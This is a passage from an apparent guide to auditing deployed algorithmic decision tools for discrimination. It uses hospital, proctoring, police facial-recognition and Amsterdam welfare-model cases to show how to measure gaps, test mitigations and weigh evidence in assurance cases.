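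A reviewer who read the 5% of files with the largest shifts in score, about 730 files, would find 55% of the people the study counts as harmed. Choosing the same number of files by group membership, or at random, would find 6%. The advantage shrinks further down the list, and finding 80% of these people requires reading 34% of the files. These figures measure how well the procedure sorts files. They are weaker evidence that it detects discrimination, because the study counts a person as harmed only if the same test changes the result. An auditor who had already run the test could list the rejections it reversed.

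The test can't detect unfairness in inputs it doesn't change. When Barach reversed every decision that the attributes had changed, the impact ratio for women rose from 0.08 to 0.45, still far below the four-fifths threshold. Education and working hours, which the procedure treats as merit, were correlated with sex. The hospital would have this problem immediately, because its flagging tool doesn't take race as an input, so changing a patient's race would never change the score.

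A deployer also has to decide how large a shift must be before a reviewer checks the file. Barach reports, without giving figures, that a threshold tuned on one data set transferred poorly to another, and advises setting a new threshold for each deployment using sample cases whose correct answers are known. If a vendor's monitoring software comes with a default threshold, the deployer should treat it as a starting point and test on its own files how many harmful decisions that threshold misses.

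### What the records leave out

Production data are real, but they are rarely complete, and the missing part can reverse a conclusion.

A production review also needs a record of the people the tool did not flag. The South Wales officer who counted false alerts did not know how many people from each group had walked past the cameras. Barcelona Activa had the same problem with the candidates TalentClue left out of its results. A deployer can avoid this problem only by listing everyone eligible before the tool runs, because the list may be impossible to rebuild later.

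**Outcomes for people refused.** An employer learns how the people it hired perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. If its tool wrongly rejects good applicants from one group, the employer won't see the mistake in its own data. To look for such mistakes, it can read a sample of rejected files, as the retailer did, or interview a small random share of the applicants below the cut-off and see how they do. The hospital can check for missed cases more easily because the people its tool doesn't flag remain its patients, and it can see which of them end up in the emergency department.

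Even a recorded outcome can be the wrong one to check predictions against. The child-welfare system is supposed to find children whose rights are at risk, but it predicts whether a child will enter a protection programme that separates them from their family. The Eticas team that audited the system tested five possible targets and found that the developers had chosen this one because the model could predict it best. Many children suffer serious harm without entering such a programme, sometimes because the programme is full or the agency never hears of them. Checking the predictions against the agency's records therefore measures how well the model predicts the agency's actions rather than how well it finds children at risk.

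The system's advertised AUC of 0.94 doesn't show how many alerts would be wrong or how many children the model would miss. Only about three children in 1,000 enter these programmes. The model triggers an alert for the 5% of children with the highest scores, and at that level it caught 73% of those who entered a programme. Applied to all 3.9 million children, it would produce roughly 195,000 alerts, of which 8,500 would be right. It would also miss 3,200 children, which a caseworker needs to know when deciding whether to ignore a child with no alert.

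**Missing group data.** The developers deliberately left indigenous status out of the model, but the auditors found that the model still gave indigenous children higher predicted risk than others, in a ratio of 1.0 to 0.78. Other variables evidently carried some of the same information, and the model's scores also rose as parents' education and the income of the municipality fell. Leaving out indigenous status made the disparity impossible to monitor from the model's own variables. The auditors recommended collecting indigenous and migrant status only for evaluation, as the hospital does with race.

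The ratio does not show whether indigenous children were worse off. A higher score may bring a family help or unwelcome attention, and some of the difference may reflect real risk. An agency that doesn't record who is indigenous can't investigate this. Outsiders can't check the audit because the authorities, who received the report in March 2020, never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard do not know whether anyone acted on it.

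Gaps in the data can also be accidental. In Barcelona, 24% of entries lacked the candidate's gender and 14.5% lacked the country of origin, so the audit's comparisons have the same weakness as the retailer's ratio.

Barcelona Activa's records contain 285 entries for non-binary candidates. Analysts shortlisted ten of them, or 3.5%. At the men's rate, they would have shortlisted about 34. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, but ten is too few to tell how large the disadvantage is. Errors are also harder to notice in small groups. According to the audit, the agency forwarded 0.077% of its 242 candidates from outside the EU to employers. That is less than one person, so one of the two figures must be wrong or refer to a different group.

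### The exam software at VU Amsterdam

A dispute in the Netherlands tested the value of a deployer's own logs as evidence after a student complained. During the pandemic, VU Amsterdam held online exams using Proctorio, a program that uses the webcam to check whether a student is present. Robin Pocornie, a Black master's student in bioinformatics, said it often failed to find her face in the 2020–21 academic year. She saw messages such as "face not found" and "room too dark", had to log in again during an exam, and took exams with a lamp shining in her face.

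Pocornie complained to the university, which asked Proctorio about it. The company denied any discrimination and referred to a study by an outside firm. The university also looked at its log data and said that she had not had unusual trouble compared with other students. She then took the case to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which gives non-binding rulings on discrimination.

European equality law helps people in her position. *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, a Dutch law article, explains that claimants do not need to produce full statistics. Once they establish facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove there was none. This rule matters for software because, the article notes, equality law gives claimants no right to see the models and data an employer uses.

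In December 2022 the Institute ruled that Pocornie had presented enough evidence to shift the burden of proof, the first time anyone had done so in a case of alleged algorithmic discrimination. PONT Data&Privacy's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022) contains a translation of the Institute's press release explaining the ruling. Both sides agreed that the software had sometimes inconvenienced her. Academic research showed that face detection generally works less well on darker skin, and she could rely on this general research because she had no effective way to examine the program herself.

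The university's evidence did not rebut this. The vendor's study was not public, so the Institute could not check it. The log data were incomplete and did not allow a sufficient comparison between Pocornie and other students. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti-cheating software could be racist, says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the university had not supplied the other students' average login times. The Institute gave the university ten weeks to provide better evidence.

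The university later produced a fuller statistical analysis of its logs. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital-rights group, examined the analysis at the request of Pocornie's supporters and argued that it did not prove the software free of discrimination. In its *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023), the group also objected that one of the university's own professors had written the analysis.

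On 17 October 2023 the Institute found that the university had not discriminated against Pocornie by using the software. According to Times Higher Education's *University’s use of online proctor in exams ‘not discriminatory’* (2023), the Institute accepted that she had not had more problems than other students, and attributed her slow login and restart to other causes, such as a poor internet connection or her glasses. It added that Proctorio or similar software might still lead to discrimination in other situations.

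Bits of Freedom criticised the Institute for looking at one student's case in isolation. Comparing one student with everyone else can answer her individual complaint but miss a disadvantage to her group. Suppose 300 students take an exam, logging in takes 60 seconds on average, and individual times typically vary by 40 seconds either way. The software adds 30 seconds for each of the 20 students with dark skin. If one of them takes 90 seconds, her time looks ordinary because many other students are slower. But the average for all 20 would stand out, because chance would rarely move an average of 20 people by 30 seconds. To compare the groups, the university would have needed to know its students' skin colour.

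Login times also don't show what students do to log in. If a lamp helped the camera find Pocornie's face, the log would show only a normal login.

A few days before the final ruling, the broadcaster RTL Nieuws published a test that did compare groups. PONT Data&Privacy's *RTL News* (2023) reports that RTL ran a database of face images through Proctorio's face detection and found that it worked significantly worse on Black faces. Proctorio objected that the test was unrealistic and that none of the images came from a webcam. The objection has some force, but the company had refused to show RTL the audit that it said proved the opposite of RTL's finding. In its *Response to RTL Nieuws*, Proctorio accepted that face detection depends on lighting. A trial with volunteers of different skin colours, using their own webcams at home, would have supplied both the realistic sessions missing from RTL's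 test and the comparison by skin colour missing from the university's evidence.

The Institute did not fault the university for failing to test the software before using it. Erasmus Magazine reports that the Institute was sympathetic to the university's reliance on the vendor's information under the pressure of the pandemic. Jansen Reventlow (2023), in *Why we should believe Black women more than we believe tech companies*, called the university negligent because it had not tried to investigate a kind of technology with well-known flaws. The British judges in *Bridges* were much stricter about a police technology trial. A deployer that buys software today, with months to choose and years of published research to read, can't expect to be excused for the same reason as the university.

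The university lost on one point, its handling of Pocornie's complaint. It had taken seven months to deal with the complaint, and the Institute attributed the delay to racial discrimination, according to Erasmus Magazine. Ad Valvas' *‘VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint’* also reports a finding of discrimination. VU Amsterdam's own statement, *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023), mentions only a lack of sufficient care. The university apologised and promised to review its complaint procedures and its use of remote exams.

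Delay in investigating a complaint can also mean losing evidence. Within a week of a complaint, a university can still save the webcam images, repeat the check in the same room and ask other students about the same exam, but months later it may have only login times. For the same reason, the hospital treats each complaint about the flagging tool as part of its production data. It dates the complaint, names someone to investigate it and orders that the patient's log entries be kept.

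### The hospital's first results

The hospital's six-month log doesn't record which patients had high need, so the analyst searches the records of all adult patients for anyone who might meet the programme's medical criteria. Clinicians read those records without seeing the scores or the patients' race. They also read a random sample of the records the search didn't select, to check whether it had missed one group more than the other. They confirm that 1,000 white and 200 Black patients had high need.

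| | White patients | Black patients |
|---|---|---|
| High need | 1,000 | 200 |
| Flagged | 800 (80%) | 136 (68%) |
| Scored below the cut-off | 160 (16%) | 44 (22%) |
| Not scored | 40 (4%) | 20 (10%) |

The gap in sensitivity is 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 5 to 19). At the white patients' rate, the tool would have flagged 160 of the Black patients, 24 more than it did.

The bottom of the interval is just above the committee's limit of 5 points. If the true gap were exactly 5 points, a measured gap of 12 or more would occur about one time in 40. The committee accepts that small risk of being wrong and concludes that its claim is false. It is much less sure how large the gap is, because the data fit both a gap of 6 points and one of 18, which would affect three times as many patients.

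If the review had excluded the patients whom the tool could not score, it would have found that the tool flagged 83% of white and 76% of Black patients, a gap of 8 points with an interval of about 1 to 14. That result would have left the claim undecided, and the vendor could have said accurately that the data did not show a gap above the limit.

The doctors had not made up for the tool's errors. Among patients the tool had not flagged, they referred 30 of the 200 white patients and six of the 64 Black patients. With those referrals included, 83% of white and 71% of Black patients reached the nurses' list, and the gap was still 12 percentage points.

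Finally, the clinicians reread the records of the 44 Black patients whom the tool scored too low. In 31 of them, the laboratory results met the criteria but the patient had very few past visits, which are one of the tool's inputs. The lack of visits could plausibly explain the low scores, but the clinicians have not yet read the 160 white patients' records, which might show the same pattern. The committee asks for that comparison, records in the file that the 12-point gap exceeds its 5-point limit, and sets a date for choosing a mitigation.

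## Showing that a mitigation worked

The hospital's committee now knows that its tool flags 80% of high-need white patients and 68% of high-need Black patients. Whatever the committee does in response, someone will want to record that the hospital "mitigated the risk". That could mean that the hospital adopted a measure, that staff carried it out, or that fewer high-need Black patients now go unflagged. Each claim needs its own evidence.

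### Adopting a measure, carrying it out and reducing the risk

A pulse oximeter is a clip that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood by shining light through a finger. In its January 2025 letter, the HHS Office for Civil Rights warned that some oximeters overestimate blood oxygen in patients of colour, who may then get care late or not at all. It suggested that hospitals teach staff about the error, require them to consider other signs of breathing trouble, and audit whether they follow the training. A hospital that did all this could make three claims:

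| Claim | Evidence for it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital adopted the measure | The signed policy, its date and the training slides | The night shift has never seen the policy |
| Staff carried it out | A random sample of charts, with the share in which staff recorded other signs | Staff record the signs but still decide by the oximeter |
| It reduced the risk | Of the patients whose blood test showed low oxygen, the share in each group who got prompt treatment, before and after | Something else changed in the same months |

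An attendance list from the training supports only the first claim, and the audit the Office suggested mainly supports the second. The third is harder to support, partly because a patient with a falsely reassuring oximeter reading may never get the blood test that would reveal the error. The hospital would need to give that test to some patients whose readings looked normal.

The Office's other example is an equation that estimates how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. A widely used 2009 version multiplies the result by 1.159 if the provider selects "Black" rather than "non-Black". If a non-Black patient's result is 18, a Black patient with the same blood test, age and sex gets 20.9. American patients can generally start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant at 20 or below, so only the non-Black patient qualifies. According to the Office, the race-adjusted equation has led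 to fewer referrals to kidney specialists and fewer places on transplant lists.

The Office suggested switching to an updated equation that does not adjust for race. A hospital can easily prove that it switched by checking that race no longer affects results on any of its systems or in reports from outside laboratories. The switch removes the difference race made to the equation's output, but the harm was missed referrals and lost waiting time. To show that this harm has shrunk, the hospital has to compare referrals for Black and non-Black patients with the same kidney function. The switch also doesn't help patients whom the old equation already kept off the waiting list, unless staff review those decisions.

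### Choosing a measure

The committee considers six measures for the flagging tool:

| Measure | At this hospital | How it could fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Replace or retrain the tool | The vendor trains a new version to predict illness instead of admissions | The new version may make different mistakes, and the old test results no longer apply |
| Remove an input | The vendor takes out past visits | Other inputs, such as past prescriptions, may carry the same information |
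| Change the threshold | Lower the cut-off from 60 to 50 | The list grows longer than the nurses can phone, and patients without a score gain nothing |
| Restrict use | Stop relying on the score for patients with few past visits | Those patients need another route to extra care |
| Train staff | Teach doctors which patients the tool tends to miss | People forget, or leave |
| Add human review | A nurse reads the records of patients with low scores or none | The nurse may be too busy, or may trust the score |

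The choice depends on the cause of the gap. Clinicians had found very few past visits in the records of 31 of the 44 Black patients the tool scored too low. They now find the same pattern for only 40 of the 160 white patients, so low scores for people who rarely see a doctor seem to explain much of the difference.

The committee decides that a nurse will check the laboratory results of every patient with no score or very few visits, and will flag those who meet the programme's criteria. The check covers patients of all races, which avoids the legal risk of giving Black patients a different cut-off. The committee also raises the cut-off from 60 to 62 to keep the list short enough for every patient on it to be phoned. Before the new period starts, it signs a revised claim that counts flags from both the tool and the nurse and keeps the 5-point limit.

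### A correction that British police reversed

Changing a threshold takes minutes and can work well, but a deployer may not accept the drawbacks. British police compare pictures of unknown suspects with about 19 million photographs of people taken in custody, and they run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software, made by Cognitec, returns photographs whose similarity to the picture exceeds a threshold. A wrong match can make an innocent person a lead in an investigation.

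For the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), testers searched for 401 people, mostly extras and police cadets, among about 180,000 custody photographs. The last three columns cover searches for people who were not in the database, so any match was false.

| Threshold | Right person found, if in the database | False match, everyone | False match, Black women | False match, white women |
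|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 3.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed every false match in the test, but the software missed the right person in about 7% more of the searches. The table also shows why a deployer should choose its measure in advance. False matches were almost 100 times as common for Black women as for white women at 0.80, but only about five times as common at 0.70. Anyone who looked only at this ratio would prefer 0.70, even though most searches at that threshold for a Black woman outside the database returned somebody else.

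Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. The National Police Chiefs' Council raised the threshold for a potential match, and wrote in its own documents that this "significantly reduces the impact of bias" by race, age and sex. The share of searches that produced a potential match also fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the change the following month.

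The fall from 56% to 14% includes both correct and false leads, so it does not show how many correct leads the police lost. The laboratory's results suggest that few correct matches would disappear, but it used only pictures that were in focus and showed the whole face. Blurred footage from a shop camera may score much lower, so the real loss could be larger. To judge the trade-off, the police needed to follow up a sample of the lost matches and count how many had identified the right person.

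The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The Home Office says the police setting finds the right person in over 99% of searches, which suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, based on the laboratory's figures. The Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data-protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs knew. A deployer may have a defensible reason to withdraw a mitigation, but it then needs a record of who decided, what problems the mitigation had caused and what replaced it.

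### Why override rates prove little

The Home Office said in December 2025 that a trained user and an investigating officer still had to review every potential match, and that investigators must always seek other evidence before acting. It said police had reissued their guidance, and it asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces used the searches.

The inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know a match was only intelligence and required further enquiries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which relays the Guardian's coverage. They also found that some investigators did not always make enough enquiries, and that in a small number of cases officers relied too heavily on the match and took inappropriate action. So the police had adopted human review but had not always carried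 it out. To find out whether human review reduces the bias, they would also need to know how often officers reject false matches for each ethnic group. The council's documents recorded no reports of wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

Field data from American health care suggest that reviewers can overrule a tool often, as in the WISeR pilot in Texas, or correct very little of its bias. In the care-management programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, doctors corrected only about a tenth as much of the bias as choosing patients by predicted illness would have. British judges had good reason to doubt the "human failsafe" in the South Wales case.

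The override rate, the share of a tool's outputs that reviewers reverse, is easy to report but is weak evidence about bias. Suppose that the retailer's hiring tool rejects 1,000 applicants from each of two groups, and that 50 of the rejections in group A and 150 in group B are wrong. Two teams of managers review the same rejections.

| | Morning team | Evening team |
|---|---|---|
| Rejections reversed in each group | 100 of 1,000 | 100 of 1,000 |
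| Wrong rejections corrected, group A | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
| Wrong rejections corrected, group B | 100 of 150 | 20 of 150 |
| Wrong rejections remaining, A and B | 10 and 50 | 10 and 130 |

Both teams have an override rate of 10% in both groups, but the morning team cuts the difference in wrong rejections from 100 people to 40, while the evening team increases it to 120. A very low override rate is just as ambiguous, since reviewers may agree with nearly everything because the tool is good or because they are not reading the files.

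The retailer therefore needs to know what share of the tool's errors reviewers correct in each group, and how many correct decisions they wrongly overturn. It can have a second manager reread a random sample of files, including those the first reviewer left unchanged, without seeing the tool's score or the first decision. It can also add files with known errors to the normal queue without telling reviewers which ones they are. If managers catch 16 of 20 planted errors for group A and 9 of 20 for group B, the retailer has reason to suspect that review is adding to the bias.

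### Amsterdam's reweighted welfare model

A correction that works in a test can still fail on new cases. Amsterdam developed a model called Smart Check to choose which welfare applications staff should investigate. An investigator could ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home, so a wrong flag could cause distress. Lighthouse Reports investigated the model in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city released the model's code for the investigation and ran the journalists' tests on its own records.

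The model used 15 facts about each application, none of which was the applicant's sex, nationality or ethnic background. The city first tried it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff investigated the flagged ones again without any consequences for the applicants. The city chose to compare the share of everyone in each group who was wrongly flagged, which was 17.7% for people without Dutch nationality and 13.7% for Dutch people. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one.

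The city then reweighted the training data. It gave more weight to past cases where a Western applicant's application had needed investigation or a non-Western applicant's had not, and less to the rest. This weakened the link the model could learn between a non-Western background and a faulty application. On the earlier applications, the retrained model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The City of Amsterdam stated in an official register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

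From June to August 2023 the city used the model on all new applications. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, although the city had wanted fewer. It was hardly better than staff at finding applications that needed investigation. In late November the city announced it would drop the project.

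The cause of the reversal remains uncertain. More than half of the cases in the training data had needed investigation, whereas staff ordinarily flagged only about 7% of people, so the threshold may have been too low. Lighthouse Reports points out that this would explain why too many people were flagged, but not why the bias changed direction. Some of the reversal could also be due to chance, since the pilot lasted only three months. The city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results, which is another reason for caution about the precise figures.

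Among applicants with nothing wrong in their applications, full-time parents were already more likely than others to be flagged. Reweighting also widened this gap, which the chosen measure did not capture. A deployer that corrects one gap should therefore recheck the other groups it tracks. Amsterdam did this and stopped when the live results were poor, which is a better record than most deployers could show. However, its evidence from before the pilot would have supported a claim that soon proved false.

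### Before and after, with something to compare

During the pilot the model completely replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two on the same applications. It had figures from before and after a change, but could not tell what would have happened without it.

Even a good result in a before-and-after comparison doesn't show on its own that the mitigation worked. If the hospital's gap narrows, the cause may be the new check, the opening of a new clinic, or fewer patients being ill in summer. The change may also reflect regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high measurement to be followed by a more ordinary one. The committee acted because it had measured a gap of 12 points. If chance had made that figure too high, the next one would probably be lower even if nobody did anything.

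A comparison group helps with all of these. Suppose the hospital introduces the nurse's check in half its clinics, drawn at random, and in the rest three months later. If the gap falls from 12 points to 3 in the clinics with the check, and from 12 to 8 in those still waiting, the estimated effect is

(12 − 3) − (12 − 8) = 5 points

and the other 4 points probably came from something that affected every clinic. The delay means that some patients wait longer for a measure that may help them, which is hard to justify if the harm is severe. It is easier to defend if the hospital has too few nurses to start everywhere at once. Splitting the clinics also leaves fewer patients in each half, so the estimate is less precise.

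A deployer that changes only how it uses a score may be able to test the change more easily. The hospital's log contains every patient's score, so the analyst can work out which patients the old cut-off would have flagged without the nurse's check, and compare the old and new arrangements on the same patients.

### The hospital's results after the change

The hospital runs the new arrangement everywhere for six months. According to the log, nurses read 60% of the records on their list, with similar shares for Black and white patients, so staff carried out the measure only in part. Clinicians then identify the high-need patients the same way as before.

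| | First six months | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| High-need white patients flagged | 800 of 1,000 (80%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| High-need Black patients flagged | 136 of 200 (68%) | 154 of 200 (77%) |
| Gap | 12 points | 3 points |
| 95% confidence interval for the gap | 5 to 19 | −3 to 9 |

The hospital's data don't show that the gap is within the committee's limit of 5 points. The measured gap is 3 points, and the difference between the groups is no longer statistically significant, but the data are compatible with a gap of up to 9 points.

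An ordinary significance test checks whether the data contradict the assumption that there is no difference. A small study seldom has enough data to do this, so it usually finds "no significant difference" whether or not one exists. In an equivalence test, the starting assumption is that the difference is as large as the limit, and the deployer has to produce data that contradict it. In practice, the whole confidence interval must fall inside the limit. The hospital's claim concerns a gap in one direction only, so only the top of the interval needs to be below 5. Analysts often use a 90% interval for such a test, which here runs from about −2 to 8 and leads to the same conclusion.

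The National Physical Laboratory used the weaker standard when it treated facial-recognition software as equitable if variation between groups was not statistically significant. At a threshold of 0.85, the software returned a false match in 1.2% of searches for Black women and none for white women, a difference the laboratory considered too small to assess as significant. Only 60 of the test subjects were Black women, and even if one Black woman in 20 were prone to false matches at some setting, a sample that size would have almost a 5% chance of including none of them. Under this standard, a vendor could make a favourable verdict more likely by testing fewer people. The laboratory also accepts variation that makes no practical difference to the people affected, which would be a sounder test if someone set a numerical limit beforehand.

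To settle its claim, the hospital needs a narrower interval. The present one extends 6.3 points either side of the measured gap, and only 2 points separate that gap from the limit. The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the hospital needs

(6.3 ÷ 2)² ≈ 10 times as many patients

or about 10,000 white and 2,000 Black patients with high need. That would take five years. It is also optimistic, because if the true gap is 3 points, a new study would measure more than 3 about half the time. For an 80% chance of success the hospital would need roughly 20 times as many patients as it has now.

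The hospital could pool its data with similar hospitals that use the same check, but a good average might hide a bad result at one of them. It would do better to reduce the gap further, which looks possible because nurses have not been reading 40% of the records on their list. If the measured gap fell to zero, nine months of data, covering about 1,500 white and 300 Black patients, would be enough to show that the mitigation worked.

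Whether the change helped is a separate question. The gap narrowed by 9 points between the two periods, but both measurements are uncertain, and the interval for the improvement runs from about −0.4 to 18. That comparison alone can't quite rule out that nothing improved. Comparing the two arrangements on the same patients gives a clearer answer:

| Patients in the second six months | White (1,000) | Black (200) |
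|---|---|---|
| The old arrangement would have flagged | 798 | 137 |
| Gained a flag under the new one | 35 | 22 |
| Lost a flag under the new one | 33 | 5 |
| The new arrangement flagged | 800 | 154 |

The old arrangement would have left a gap of 11.3 points, so the change reduced it by 8.3. The interval for that reduction is about 3 to 14 points, much narrower than before because differences between two sets of patients no longer add uncertainty. The hospital can say with some confidence that the change reduced the risk, but it still can't say that the gap is within its limit.

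The table also shows that 38 high-need patients lost their flag because of the higher cut-off. The committee had insisted that sensitivity for white patients must not fall. Measured sensitivity for this group rose by 0.2 points, with an interval of −1.4 to 1.8, so a small fall is possible but a large one is unlikely. The analyst gives the nurses the names of the patients who lost a flag, because they still need care.

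### Looking for a less discriminatory alternative

A mitigation can reduce a risk and still leave more discrimination than necessary. American law addresses this through the concept of a less discriminatory alternative, which is another practice that would serve the deployer's purpose about as well with less unequal results. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII, the claimant first shows that a practice has unequal effects. If the employer replies that the practice serves a genuine business need, the claimant must prove that a less discriminatory alternative was available without undue hardship to win.

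A deployer can search for alternatives more easily than a claimant because it has the records. The hospital's analyst can use the log to work out how many extra phone calls each possible cut-off would cause and how much it would narrow the gap, then compare the results with the nurse's check. Some scholars cited by Cen and colleagues want the law to require a reasonable search before a deployer puts a system into use. An exhaustive search may not be possible, since other researchers have shown that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable.

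Cen and colleagues consider the harder case of an outsider who has little data and no access to the model. They imagine plotting every possible model on a graph, with prediction error on one axis and the gap between groups on the other. The lowest error achievable at each gap forms a curve called the Pareto frontier. If the disputed model lies well above the curve, another model could predict equally well with a smaller gap. Drawing the curve normally means training many models as large as the disputed one, which few claimants can afford.

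The researchers derived a formula for estimating the curve from small models. In simplified form it is

lowest error at gap *g* = *B*(*N*, *D*) + *h*(*g*)

where *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model and *D* is the number of examples in its training data. The term *B* falls as the model and its training data grow, while *h* sets the shape of the curve. More computing power therefore moves the curve down without changing its shape. An auditor can train small models with different penalties for unequal results, fit the formula to the best of them, and insert the size of the disputed model. The formula has seven unknown constants, so as few as seven good small models might be enough.

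The auditor still needs test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of *N* and *D*. That is less than a claimant would need to train a rival model, and it doesn't expose the vendor's model. The formula is also meant to err in the vendor's favour. The true curve may be lower than the estimate, so there should be at least as much room for improvement as the estimate shows.

This method is promising but not yet established as evidence. Cen and colleagues tested it only on artificial data, with 10,000 cases and 20 inputs, and found that several different curves could fit the same results. They acknowledge that a court may not accept proof that a better model exists unless it sees that model, though the estimate could support a request for more access. The formula measures the gap in average predictions, so the hospital could not use it directly for a claim about sensitivity.

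Claimants and deployers have a simpler option if a competing product is just as accurate and less discriminatory. Before renewing its contract, the hospital can ask another vendor to let it test a rival tool on the records of the same 1,200 high-need patients and a sample of patients who don't need extra care. It can then compare the two tools on the gap, the sensitivity for each group and the number of unnecessary calls.

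## Putting the evidence together and judging it

The hospital now has a sales contract, a consultancy's report, a model card, a journal paper, two production reviews and a folder of minutes. A reviewer could read all of them without learning which document supports which statement. The hospital therefore has to arrange the material as an argument that states its claim first, then the reasons for believing it, the evidence for each reason, and the remaining doubts.

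### Assurance cases

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have long written arguments of this kind, called safety cases, to justify putting a system into use. An assurance case can make the same kind of argument about any property, including fairness. *Ethical Assurance* (2021) adopts a definition of an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will work as intended in a defined setting. The writer breaks the main claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for a document to support it.

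*Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024) sketches a fairness case for a tool that predicts which patients with type 2 diabetes are at high risk of developing high blood pressure. The top claim is that the tool is fair. A claim below it is that the tool does not discriminate against patients, and a narrower one is that it does not discriminate against marginalised sub-groups. Other claims are about the people around the tool, for example that clinicians should know how much weight to give a prediction and that whoever monitors the tool should have the time and skill to do it. Meeting records could support a claim about who took part in the design, but a claim about discrimination needs measurements. If only a specialist would see why a document supports a claim, the case should explain the connection in plain language.

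Writing the argument down exposes choices that nobody has justified. The developers of the diabetes tool filled gaps in patients' records with the average from other patients. If one group's records have more gaps, this could make its sickest members look ordinary. They also judged the tool by accuracy and Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement between predictions and outcomes beyond chance, because their software reported both by default. Neither measure compares groups, so they can't support the claim about sub-groups. Kaas and colleagues offer the case as an illustration, and nobody could rely on it without results for each group.

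A well-organized safety case can still lack evidence for part of its claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a government pilot in which an AI model replaced one of the two people who score companies' bids for contracts. The claim was that the new process was at least as "safe, fair, and reliable" as the old one. In a trial on 200 synthetic bids, inconsistency between reviewers averaged 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two people. Those figures bear on reliability, but the argument needed a separate figure for fairness, because two reviewers who both mark down small firms would still agree with each other.

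A case should also record the reasons it might be wrong, which safety engineers call defeaters. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can fly safely in the current wind, unless there is turbulence higher up. The paper draws on 46 publications to set out 16 criteria for recording a defeater, including who raised it, which version it concerns, how the team responded, what risk remains and what should reopen the question. It also recommends keeping the arguments the team rejected. The researchers have tried the cards on only two systems, so it is too early to say whether the cards help reviewers find more faults.

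One of the hospital's entries might concern the limit it noted beside its claim, that the medical criteria miss undiagnosed illness. A clinician objects that such illness may be more common among Black patients who rarely see a doctor. The committee records that the true gap could be larger than the measured one and agrees to reopen the question if a screening programme finds many undiagnosed patients.

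### What each kind of evidence can support

The hospital can use this table to decide where each document belongs in the argument.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it can't establish | Usual fault | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General attestation | The vendor made a statement on a certain date | How any group fares | It names no group, measure or test | Ask for counts by group |
| Model card | What the vendor reports about one version | Results at the deployer's site | Results for the relevant group are missing | Ask for them at the deployer's cut-off |
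| Peer-reviewed study | How the tested version performed on the study's patients | How the current version performs elsewhere | It tested an older version or another use | Repeat the test on local records |
| Audit of the vendor's assertions | The vendor described its tests accurately | That the results were good | Readers take it for a new measurement | Obtain the criteria and the figures |
| Internal bias audit | Whether the tool's results differ on local records | What staff do with the results | Too few people, or a plan written afterwards | Sign the plan first and pool data |
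| Production review | What happened to people in live use | The cause of a gap, from counts alone | Some people or outcomes are missing | List everyone eligible and read a sample of cases |
| Policies and training records | The deployer adopted a measure | That staff followed it, or that it helped | The deployer files them as proof of results | Check a random sample of cases |
| Test of a mitigation | Whether a change reduced the gap | That the remaining gap is acceptable, unless the test is large enough | There is nothing to compare the result with | Compare the old and new arrangements on the same people |
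| Complaints | Something may have gone wrong for a particular person | How common the problem is | Nobody investigates in time | Save the records and look for similar cases |

A good result in one document can hide a problem that another document would reveal. *Justified Evidence Collection for Argument-based AI Fairness Assurance* (Sabuncuoglu, Burr and Maple, 2025) builds a case about whether FinBERT, a language model that labels financial news as positive, negative or neutral, treats news from richer and poorer regions fairly. FinBERT's developers had reported an accuracy of 0.88, but it scored 0.57 on Indian financial news, where guessing would have scored about 0.33. Tests on three common fairness measures found no significant difference between groups.

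A bank would have missed the fall in accuracy if it had filed only the fairness tests, and would have been too confident about Indian news if it had filed only the developers' figure. Differences in how people labelled the two sets of articles may explain some of the fall, so it doesn't prove regional bias, but it is a good reason for the bank to test the model on the news it plans to use.

### When documents repeat one source

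Suppose the flagging tool's vendor sends the hospital a certificate with the model card, and a brochure that calls the tool "independently verified". The brochure relies on the certificate, which comes from a firm that checked the card's figures against the vendor's files. All three documents therefore rest on the same test.

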